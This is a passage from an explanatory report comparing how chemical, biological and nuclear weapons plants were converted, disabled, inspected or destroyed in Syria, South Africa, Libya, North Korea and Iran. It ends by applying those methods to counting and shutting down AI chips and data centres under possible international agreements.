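An owner can ask to convert a plant instead if it has a compelling need. The members vote on the request. The owner must still destroy all specialised equipment and remove any special building features, such as ventilation built for nerve agents. Afterwards the plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other civilian factory. For ten years inspectors may enter any part of the plant at any time, and the owner reports each year on what it makes. The OPCW's Executive Council then decides what checks should continue. The Allied inspectors in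 Germany had no comparable right to return to a converted works after they left in 1927.

The deadline for conversions was 2003, six years after the Convention took effect. Libya joined in 2004 and wanted to make medicines at Rabta, its former chemical weapons plant, so the members changed the rule for latecomers.

According to IDSA (2013), an article from an Indian research institute, 13 states had declared 70 chemical weapons plants, among them the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India and Japan. The states had by then destroyed 43 of the plants and converted 21, and inspectors had made 451 visits, an average of between six and seven per plant. Syria's 27 plants raised the total to 97. According to the United Nations, states had destroyed or converted all 97 by the end of 2018. NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, reports that 74 were destroyed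 and 23 converted, with seven of the converted plants still under OPCW monitoring.

Destroying the weapons took longer. The United States was the last member to finish destroying its declared stockpile, on 7 July 2023, as the OPCW (2023) confirmed.

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies involvement. If Britain is right, Russia either left some of its chemical programme off its declaration or made the agent later. The inspectors' record of dismantled plants would look the same in either case.

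### The inspection nobody requests

The Convention provides for challenge inspections in response to this kind of suspicion. Any member can have the OPCW inspect a suspected site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop an abusive request only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours.

The inspected state gets 12 hours' notice before the team lands. From landing, it has up to 36 hours to bring the team to the edge of the site and up to 108 hours to let it in, so entry can come five days after notice. The state may cover equipment and switch off computer screens to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. In Iraq, trucks carrying nuclear equipment disappeared from a barracks in less than five days, but a factory cannot be driven away, and traces of nerve agent can survive in its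 concrete and drains.

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the Convention took effect. The OPCW's inspectors regularly practise for one.

Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. The request must name a site, which may reveal how the government learned about it. The government may also be wrong. In 1993, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the United States insisted that a Chinese freighter, the Yin He, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. A search in a Saudi port found none, and China demanded an apology. Even if the accuser is right, the accused government has five days to remove evidence, and a report that found nothing would help it more than no report. The accuser can also expect requests to inspect its own laboratories.

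There are also less demanding options. A member can ask another for clarification, privately or through the Executive Council, and the OPCW has set up special teams for Syria.

The reasons do not seem sufficient to explain 29 years without a single attempt. Disuse has probably become another cause, because the first request would look like an extraordinary accusation when nobody has made one before. In its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the UK government accused Russia of the Salisbury attack, of poisoning the opposition politician Alexei Navalny and of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. As a next step, it asked for an independent OPCW finding on who was responsible in Ukraine. Such a finding can establish guilt for an attack, but it doesn't give inspectors access to Russian laboratories.

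### What Syria declared

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan to disarm Syria instead. Syria joined the Convention, and the Security Council made the plan binding.

Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab affairs, reports that Bashar al-Assad's government declared 41 facilities at 23 sites. The facilities included 18 production facilities and eight mobile units for filling munitions. These 26 and a ricin laboratory that Syria declared in 2014 apparently make up the OPCW's total of 27.

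In the first stage, Syrian crews cut up mixing and filling equipment with torches and grinders while inspectors watched. The OPCW announced on 31 October 2013, only 17 days after the Convention took effect for Syria, that the crews had made the production and filling plants inoperable. Two of the 23 sites were too dangerous for inspectors to reach, but they verified one by giving Syrian staff a sealed camera to film it.

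In 2014 Syria shipped out its declared chemicals, 1,308 tonnes according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*, and other states destroyed them. Destroying the production facilities took much longer. The last 12 were seven reinforced aircraft hangars and five tunnels. The Syrian government proposed to weld the doors shut, but the United States insisted on destruction. In July 2014 they agreed on a compromise under which Syria would blow up the hangars and seal the tunnels permanently with concrete, and the OPCW would monitor the tunnels. Fighting delayed the work, and inspectors did not confirm the destruction of the last declared facility until 2018.

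By then the OPCW had spent four years questioning the declaration. Inspectors found traces of agents that Syria said it had never made, and Syria repeatedly amended its account. In 2020 the OPCW concluded that Syria had made or weaponised nerve agents at a plant it claimed never to have used. By May 2026, inspectors had resolved only seven of the 26 problems they had reported since 2014.

Chemical attacks also resumed. Many involved chlorine, which waterworks use to disinfect water, so an air force can drop cylinders of it from helicopters without needing a weapons plant. In one such attack, on Kafr Zita in October 2016, the Syrian air force injured 35 people, according to an OPCW finding cited in The Syrian Observer's *Syria Advances in Eradicating the Chemical Weapons Legacy and Deepening International Cooperation*. The sarin attacks of 2017 in Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun cast more doubt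 on Syria's disarmament because sarin, unlike chlorine, has no civilian supply. Syria had either kept some of its sarin or the ingredients for it, or made more.

In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made the weapons used in Ltamenah, along with everything else it was hiding. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights in the organisation. The United States had bombed Syrian targets after Khan Shaykhun and again after the chlorine attack on Douma in 2018, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). Syria did not give inspectors a complete declaration after either the strikes or the suspension.

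### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government invited OPCW inspectors to look wherever they wanted, and they began their visits in March 2025. In addition to the 26 declared locations, more than 100 others may have been involved in chemical weapons work, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

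The early results in Syria were modest. Samples that inspectors took from decaying buried barrels in August 2025 showed a chemical warfare agent, and samples from the same barrels in January 2026 showed a second one. The OPCW (2026) reports that inspectors visited eight undeclared locations in November 2025 and January 2026. Syrian officials handed over 37 boxes of documents in the first months of 2026.

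Inspectors in Syria met setbacks despite the goodwill of Syrian officials. The officials reported 75 empty cylinders, suspected of having contained chemical agents, at an abandoned military site, but someone removed them and cut them up for scrap before inspectors could examine them. Syria opened an investigation and blamed a lapse in coordination. The inspectors also had to deal with landmines, and they suspended work in the country for several weeks from mid-March 2026 because of threats in the region.

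In May 2026 a team visited high-priority undeclared locations along the northern coast and in central Syria. It found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "momentous discovery" (UN Geneva, 2026). *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, written by Fadel Abdulghany for a Syrian human rights group, lists more than 70 munitions, ingredients for sarin, mixing and storage equipment, and hexamine, a stabiliser that investigators had linked to the Ghouta attack.

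Syria corrected its declaration in June. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* describes what it added.

| | Declared under Assad | Found or added since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 26 | Over 100 more suspected; two storage sites added in June 2026 |
| Production facilities | 27, all destroyed | One added in June 2026 |
| Chemicals | About 1,300 tonnes, all destroyed | A nerve agent ingredient added; amount not published |
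| Munitions | Destroyed in 2013 and 2014 | Dozens found in May 2026; 42 bombs destroyed in August |

The members restored Syria's rights on 9 July. By October the government had handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, though its foreign minister warned that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed others. In November 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new head, said a team had earlier that month identified what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to SANA's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*.

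Abdulghany calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. Al-Bab allows that some omissions may have been unintentional, and officials in a country at war could well have lost track of a few barrels. But they are much less likely to have forgotten a production facility and two storage sites through ten years of questions.

UNSCOM in Iraq and the OPCW in Syria both reported large quantities they could not account for. The missing weapons mostly no longer existed in Iraq, but some still did in Syria. Inspectors could not distinguish the two cases from the unexplained quantities alone. The best clue was that Syria kept using chemical weapons, while Iraq did not use them after 1991.

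The new Syrian government's UN ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, told the Security Council in September 2026 that Israeli attacks had forced officials to cancel inspection visits and had at times stopped the destruction work completely. Israel has bombed suspected chemical sites in Syria to keep the weapons out of hostile hands. A strike on an undeclared store may destroy some munitions, but it also scatters the evidence inspectors need to work out how many there were.

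### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Soviet Union ran its largest secret weapons programme while party to a treaty that had no inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and the Soviet government was one of its three official sponsors. That government had recently set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and it expanded the network after signing the treaty.

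In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave no one the right to inspect the site. The only remedy was a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto. Reliable details came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989, and from President Boris Yeltsin, who admitted the biological weapons programme in 1992.

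That September Russia agreed with the United States and Britain on mutual visits to biological sites. Western teams visited several Russian civilian institutes, and Russian teams visited Pfizer plants in the United States. The drug industry disliked having foreign inspectors near its commercial secrets, Russia would not open its military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system for the treaty, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch violators and would expose company secrets.

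One of the largest Soviet plants was at Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, which left it outside Russia when the Soviet Union broke up. The Soviets had built it in the 1980s to take over anthrax production after the Sverdlovsk accident. It had ten fermenters of 20,000 litres each, and the Soviets kept it in reserve for a war rather than running it at full capacity. Ken Alibek, who directed the plant before he defected to the United States in 1992, said it could make 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in 220 days of wartime production.

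Kazakhstan inherited the plant in 1991, had no use for it, and let an American team inspect it in 1995. The United States first helped pay to convert part of the site to making medicines, but the venture failed commercially. From the late 1990s it paid to remove and destroy the equipment and to decontaminate and demolish the main buildings. The money came from the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which Congress funded disarmament in former Soviet states. Other Western grants funded civilian research by scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills abroad.

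Dismantling Stepnogorsk was easy compared with the work in Iraq or Syria, because Kazakhstan, the plant's new owner, wanted it gone and someone else paid. But the work removed only what was in Kazakhstan. Many of the plant's Russian specialists had already returned to Russia, and the Russian military still knew how to make the agent. It never admitted the Western teams to its main biological laboratories, at Sergiyev Posad, Kirov and Yekaterinburg.

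## Nuclear plants dismantled, disabled and restarted, 1989 to 2026

Kazakhstan inherited its anthrax plant and never wanted it. South Africa's government built its own nuclear weapons and later dismantled them, both in secret, before any inspector had seen them. Libya, North Korea and Iran gave up or limited their nuclear plants after negotiating with other governments. The methods ranged from sealing a reactor to flying equipment to Tennessee. North Korea and Iran later restarted their plants.

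### South Africa: bombs dismantled before the inspectors came

F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989 and soon ordered a study of how to dismantle the country's six nuclear weapons. They had a simple design in which a gun fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The uranium came from the Y Plant, a pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria. Waldo Stumpf of the state's Atomic Energy Corporation chaired the committee that ran the dismantling, and Stumpf (1995) gives its timetable.

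Operators shut the Y Plant on 1 February 1990. Technicians began to dismantle the first bomb in July and had almost finished the work by the end of June 1991, while a retired academic audited the process. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991 and sent the IAEA its baseline declaration on 30 October. The declaration covered nuclear material and plants, but South Africa did not mention that it had made bombs. Stumpf argues that the treaty's obligations apply only from the day a state joins, so his government had no duty to reveal them. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993. By then the inspectors had spent 16 months checking the accounts of a weapons programme that South Africa had not admitted.

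They had to establish whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made. Their method resembled UNSCOM's material balances in Iraq. They applied it to uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + in the waste + lost or left in the plant

Most of the trouble came from the waste, which filled more than 270 cylinders. Together they held far more uranium-235 than the bombs did, but it was spread thinly through depleted uranium. Because depleted uranium is worth little, the operators had never mixed the contents evenly or measured them precisely. If the cylinders held 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235 (an invented figure) and the measurements were off by 5 per cent, the error would be 50 kilograms, roughly enough for one of the South African bombs.

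The inspectors therefore compared the plant's operating records with its declared output. The records had to account for long interruptions. In August 1979 a runaway gas reaction stopped the plant until April 1980, and operators did not withdraw highly enriched uranium again until July 1981. In the second half of 1986 they made power station fuel instead. The comparison took 21 months, and in September 1993 the IAEA's member states accepted that the declaration was complete.

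South Africa invited the agency to every site of its old weapons programme, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). The inspectors confirmed that the bomb hardware was gone and that dual-use equipment had moved to other work, and they supervised the destruction of two underground test shafts. *South Africa*, an archived note from the time of the 1993 inspections, adds that the government claimed to have destroyed its drawings and computer software. Like Iraq in 1991, South Africa had destroyed its weapons without inspectors present, but its account was much easier to believe because it had kept the plant's records and offered visits "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason".

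Nobody has tried to reverse the dismantling. South Africa probably could have, since the whole weapons programme had cost only about $200 million and the country kept more than 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, under IAEA seal, and its engineers. By 1995 they were building a prototype laser enrichment plant, also under inspection, in the cleared Y Plant building. Stumpf writes that South Africa disarmed because the threat on its borders had faded and because reform at home meant it would benefit from joining the treaty. He does not discuss the suspicion, common abroad, that the white government preferred not to leave bombs to its successors. Either motive would explain why de Klerk wanted the dismantling to be thorough.

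### Libya: a programme bought abroad and shipped out

Libya never had a working enrichment plant. Muammar Gaddafi's government bought most of its programme from a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment work. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. A workshop in Malaysia made parts, dealers shipped them through Dubai, and firms in Turkey, Europe and South Africa supplied much of the rest. In 2004 South African police found eleven containers of equipment for the Libyan plant near Johannesburg. One of the businessmen involved had earlier supplied South Africa's own enrichment programme.

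Libyan officials began negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States in March 2003. That October the two governments arranged for a German-owned ship to divert to Italy, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. In December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of equipment and material to Tennessee, including centrifuge parts and uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. The bomb designs left separately under IAEA seal. A ship collected heavier equipment in March 2004.

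Removal worked in Libya because the country could not make the parts itself. Its engineers had assembled only small groups of test centrifuges. To restart, Libya would have had to buy everything again, and its suppliers were going out of business. Khan confessed on Pakistani television that February, and police in several countries pursued his associates. Losing these suppliers probably added as much to the time Libya would have needed to rebuild as the flight to Tennessee did.

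The designs were harder to deal with. Investigators found electronic copies of bomb drawings on computers belonging to Khan's Swiss associates. The Swiss government had the files destroyed in 2007, but nobody knows how many other copies exist.

Rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011 with the help of NATO aircraft. The new authorities found chemical munitions that he had not declared, but no hidden nuclear programme. North Korean officials said publicly that Libya had been foolish to disarm.

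### Yongbyon frozen, 1994 to 2002

North Korea made its plutonium at Yongbyon, a complex north of Pyongyang. A factory there produced uranium fuel rods, a small reactor irradiated them, and a reprocessing plant dissolved the spent rods to extract the plutonium. Two larger reactors were under construction. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised the United States to freeze all of these facilities in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors. Workers sealed 8,000 spent fuel rods in cans, and IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze.

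The freeze left every machine in place. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and oil deliveries stopped. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002) records that North Korea disabled the seals and cameras that December. Removing the monitoring equipment took three days. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times, and his colleagues at Stanford University date the reactor's restart to January 2003. By the end of June the reprocessing plant had extracted an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium from the canned fuel rods, enough for four or five bombs.

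Neglect during the freeze nevertheless did damage that the negotiators had not asked for. One building of the fuel factory deteriorated so badly that the North Koreans abandoned it. Hecker judged that the two unfinished reactors could not be saved. They could have produced up to 300 kilograms of plutonium a year, about 50 times what the small reactor could make. Eight years without construction or proper maintenance thus removed nearly all of North Korea's planned capacity, but the small reactor needed only weeks to restart.

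### Yongbyon disabled, 2007 to 2009

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. The following year it agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea to shut Yongbyon again, and this time to disable it. In return, it would receive fuel oil and other aid worth a million tons of oil, and the United States would move towards removing it from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. An October 2007 note from USIP, an American research institute, reports that at least one government wanted disablement to include a ban on maintenance, because North Korea had restarted Yongbyon so quickly in 2003.

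Hecker inspected the work in February 2008. His report, in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008), lists 12 steps, of which ten were complete by then. At the fuel factory, workers had removed dissolving tanks, about ten furnaces and eight lathes. At the reactor, they had cut cooling pipes and stripped the wooden interior from the cooling tower. At the reprocessing plant, they had removed the drives of the machines that moved and cut spent fuel, and severed two of the four steam lines. They stored all the removed machinery.

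The core of the reprocessing plant stayed intact because the North Koreans needed the plant to treat the 80 cubic metres of highly radioactive waste it still held. They also refused to bend or sell their unused fuel rods. Hecker considered this important because bending the rods would have added several months to a restart, and selling them about a year.

North Korean officials used the pace of the work to bargain. They first unloaded 80 fuel rods a day from the reactor, then slowed to 30 when aid fell behind. By mid-February they had removed 1,440 of the 8,000 rods, and at the slower rate the rest would take until late September instead of May. One official told the visitors that North Korea was matching the speed of the five other governments. The committee's staff report confirms that deliveries were late, though it attributes the delays to administrative difficulties.

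On 27 June 2008 North Korea blew up the cooling tower in front of foreign television crews. In September it removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant and barred inspectors from entering (PBS, 2008). North Korea let them back in the next month, after the United States took it off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The two sides then failed to agree on how to verify North Korea's declaration.

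The final break came in April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a rocket launch. On 14 April North Korea told the inspectors to leave and announced that it would reactivate all its facilities (IAEA, 2009). The IAEA reported that the inspectors removed their seals and switched off their cameras on 15 April and left the next day.

Hecker's forecasts can be set against what followed.

| Plant | Forecast in February 2008 | What happened |
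|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plant | A matter of months | North Korea announced a restart 11 days after ordering the inspectors out, and completion about four months later |
| Reactor | 6 to 12 months for the whole complex, or 12 to 18 if all the steps were complete and the unused fuel was gone | Idle until 2013, then running within about six months of an announced decision |
| Fuel factory | Close to a year for the parts needed to reload the reactor | No outside observer recorded a restart date |

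The announcement of 25 April, quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 27 April, 2009* (2009), may have been premature. Workers may also have begun putting the machinery back in September 2008, when no inspector could enter. Either way, the plant returned to service faster than Hecker had expected. The simplest reason, given in *Time*, is that the removed equipment was nearby. Jeffrey Lewis, an analyst quoted in the article, concluded that next time the equipment should leave the country.

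The reactor took much longer to restart, but the demolished cooling tower was not much of an obstacle. The chief engineer had told Hecker that rebuilding even the tower's interior would take a year, but his colleagues instead cooled the reactor by pumping water from a nearby river. Fuel was a harder problem, because less than a quarter of a reactor load was ready to use in 2008 and the rest needed cladding. The forecast for the reactor looks reasonable compared with the six months the restart took in 2013, though outsiders do not know when the government gave the order.

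Disablement still had some value. The reactor stood idle for about six years. Had it been running, it would have produced about 36 kilograms of plutonium in that time, enough for six bombs. But North Korea had another route to bomb material, uranium enrichment. Its officials told the Americans in 2008 that it had no enrichment programme. In November 2010 they showed Hecker a hall at Yongbyon with what they said were 2,000 centrifuges, in a building that had belonged to the fuel factory.

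North Korea's later gestures were even easier to undo. In May 2018 about two dozen journalists watched explosions at the Punggye-ri nuclear test site, but North Korea invited no technical experts. By 2022 UN investigators had reported that the country had reopened a test tunnel there. At Sohae, workers partly dismantled a rocket engine test stand in 2018 and rebuilt it in about a week after talks with the United States collapsed in February 2019.

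### Iran: sealed storage, concrete and counted parts

Iran's agreement with six powers in July 2015 was far more detailed. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed. It kept 5,060 enriching uranium at Natanz and 1,044 without uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. Technicians moved the other 13,000 or so into storage at Natanz under IAEA seals and cameras. Iran refused to destroy them, and they also served as spares. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and agreed to hold no more than 300 kilograms, enriched to at most 3.67 per cent.

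Iran had been building a reactor at Arak that was well suited to making plutonium. In January 2016 workers removed the vessel at the reactor's core and filled the vessel's openings with concrete. Three years later the head of Iran's nuclear organisation revealed that his staff had secretly bought a duplicate set of the vessel's tubes before pouring the concrete.

The agreement also covered centrifuge manufacturing. For 20 years inspectors were to account for every rotor tube, the part that spins, and every bellows, the flexible joint that connects tubes in some designs. Iran could not equip a secret plant without these parts, so inspectors who kept an unbroken count of them would detect a diversion even if they did not know where the plant was. American officials estimated that the agreement's limits lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three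 months to about a year.

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, still cites 16 consecutive agency reports confirming Iran's compliance, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* (2026). In July 2019 Iran exceeded the 300-kilogram stockpile limit and the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit. That November it announced that it would resume enrichment at Fordow, where the centrifuges were still in place, and it began four days later.

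Iran brought the stored centrifuges back more gradually. It started up a first group of an advanced model in November 2020 and several more groups by the middle of 2021. The government chose this pace to put pressure on Washington, and its engineers could surely have worked faster. By then Iran was enriching to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent that bomb designers prefer, and by 2022 American officials estimated that it could produce enough material for one bomb in weeks.

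### A broken record

In February 2021 Iran stopped allowing the agreement's extra inspections. The IAEA's cameras kept filming in the centrifuge workshops, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over if the agreement was revived. In June 2022, after the agency's board criticised it, Iran removed 27 cameras. Rafael Grossi, the director general, warned that the agency had three to four weeks before it could no longer reconstruct the record, but no arrangement followed.

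Inspectors could still visit Natanz and Fordow and count the centrifuges installed there, but they no longer knew how many rotors and bellows Iran was making or where the finished machines went. By 2025 Iran could have stockpiled centrifuges for an undeclared site, and later inspections of the known plants could not have ruled this out.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement for failing since 2019 to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites, according to a November 2026 IAEA report whose text the Iranian news site Tabnak published. The same day Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning.

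### What the bombing destroyed and what it left uncertain

The Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June, and American aircraft and missiles struck three nuclear sites on the 22nd. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants whose locations the attackers knew. It also hit the unfinished reactor at Arak and a factory at Isfahan that converted uranium between chemical forms. Trump said the programme had been "obliterated".

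That was too strong, because nobody outside Iran could account for the uranium. Just before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. Grossi said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them, according to an Associated Press report carried by Castanet, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. That amount fits easily on one lorry. In March 2026 Grossi said he believed much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, Asharq Al-Awsat reported, but no inspector had seen it. The whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kilograms at lower enrichment are also unknown, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

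The IAEA does not know exactly where the fourth enrichment plant is, or whether it holds nuclear material. Diplomats think it may be in the Isfahan tunnels. The bombers may have hit it, missed it, or hit an empty hall. The number of spare centrifuges is also uncertain, because the count had lapsed three years before the bombing began.

Before June 2025, inspectors worked in Iran almost every day. The agency stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September on terms for resuming inspections, and inspectors returned to several undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power station and a research reactor in Tehran. Late that month, UN sanctions took effect again under a procedure that Britain, France and Germany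 had started in August. In November, the agency's board demanded an account of the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and heavy fighting continued into April. In November, the United States, France, Germany and Britain told the board that inspectors had worked only at Bushehr since February, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Bushehr produces electricity and has little to do with the missing material.

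The board had voted 23 to 3 on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says little is likely to come of the referral, because Russia and China voted against it and can veto any action. The article dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026, but The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* gives 12 June 2025. Both can be right, since Najafi also mentions a board resolution of June 2026. The earlier finding concerned old undeclared sites, and the later one concerned Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the strikes.

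Grossi repeated in his report of 13 November 2026 that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared uranium in peaceful use. Libnanews rightly adds that this is a failure of control and does not prove that Iran has diverted anything. Grossi proposed "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026), but Iran had not accepted a date for it by the end of November.

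The IAEA estimates that converting compounds of highly enriched uranium into metal components for a weapon takes one to three weeks, but by mid-November 2026 its inspectors had not seen Iran's stock for 17 months. The agency had already called the check "long overdue" in a report quoted that spring in Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?*

Bombing does have the advantage over inspection that it can skip the argument between governments about what to do, which was the slowest stage in most of the earlier cases. Iran cannot now enrich uranium on its former scale in any plant known to outsiders, and rebuilding Natanz and Fordow would take years. But the attackers then had to use espionage to learn what inspectors had previously reported to them, and the United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. The Control Commission also paid informers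 in the 1920s, but it could send officers to check their tips.

The strikes also gave Iran an argument against readmitting inspectors. Najafi asks why his country should describe the location of its uranium to an agency whose members include the states that bombed it. The Business Times points out that military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Iran, Russia and China say that full inspections can resume only when the attacks and threats have ended and Iran has credible guarantees against new ones. A government could naturally take this position whether or not it had something to hide. In Iraq, too, inspectors stayed out for almost four years after the air strikes of December 1998.

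### Comparing the methods

| Method | Where | Observed time to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze under seal | Yongbyon, 1994 | About a month for the reactor; never for the two unfinished reactors |
| Disablement, parts stored on site | Yongbyon, 2007–2009 | Under two weeks claimed for reprocessing; about six months for the reactor, after years idle |
| Machines idle but in place | Fordow, 2016 | Four days after the announcement |
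| Machines in sealed storage | Natanz, 2016 | First advanced group running 16 months after Iran began exceeding limits |
| Material shipped abroad, plants kept | Iran's enriched uranium, 2015 | Back above the limit by July 2019 |
| Equipment shipped abroad | Libya, 2004 | Not reversed |
| Destruction by the owner | South Africa, 1990–1993 | Not attempted |
| Core filled with concrete | Arak, 2016 | Not reversed when Israel bombed the site in 2025 |
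| Destruction from the air | Natanz and Fordow, 2025 | Unknown, because no inspector has returned |

Four countries are too few to show that removal and destruction work better than the other methods in the table. De Klerk and Gaddafi had decided to give up their weapons programmes, so they accepted methods that were hard to reverse. North Korea and Iran wanted to be able to restart if the other side broke its promises, so they bargained for methods that preserved that option. South Africa might have stayed disarmed even if it had only locked the Y Plant, and North Korea might have built a new reprocessing plant if somebody had demolished the old one.

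Comparisons within one country are more informative, because the same government made the decisions about all its plants. North Korea restarted its small reactor twice but never recovered the two large ones, which it had badly wanted in 1994. Iran was running its centrifuges again within two years of first breaking the limits, while the Arak reactor had still not run after nine years, despite the spare tubes. This suggests that the physical method matters. The evidence is not conclusive, because a government bargaining over what to surrender will give up what it needs least. Iran could do without plutonium from Arak as long as it could enrich uranium at Natanz.

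## Counting, shutting down and destroying AI chips

A government that agreed to close an AI data centre could use the methods that Iran, Libya and North Korea used on their nuclear plants. It could switch the machines off under seal, store them, ship them abroad or destroy them. Nobody has yet done any of this to a data centre under an international agreement, so the evidence consists of proposals, engineering estimates and arithmetic.

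### What a data centre contains

An AI data centre is one or more buildings filled with racks of servers. A server often holds eight AI chips, and fast cables connect the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one model. The rest of the site supplies electricity and removes heat. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, reports in *AI data centers* that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

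Analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents, where one equals the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, so inspectors who watched only those three would miss three-quarters of the world's capacity.

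Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the biggest sites Epoch knows of by the power available to their computing hardware. In November 2026 the largest was New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic use, with about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene had about 824, roughly what the city of San Diego uses. These are outsiders' estimates, and about one in five is probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

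New Carlisle could run roughly 900,000 H100s if it used that chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* finds that a data centre needs about twice the rated power of its chips. An inspector who checked one chip a minute for eight hours each working day would need more than seven years to check them all. By comparison, the nuclear inspectors in Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges to count.

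Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. China's sites are smaller. Huawei's centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

Proposals focus on chips more than on buildings, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) give several reasons for this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A developer can spread the training of one model over many sites, and a secret site may be hard to find. Chips are also closer to the activity governments want to limit, and very few companies can make them.

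AI chips are dual-use equipment, like the lathes in German arms works. The same chip can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an existing one, so an inspector cannot establish a violation just by finding a hall full of chips.

### What governments have agreed

By the end of November 2026 no government had agreed to limit its computing capacity. The United States and China were discussing narrower subjects. In September, American officials proposed a system for warning each other of AI incidents, but left chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). A few days later, the two countries agreed on a safety channel (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

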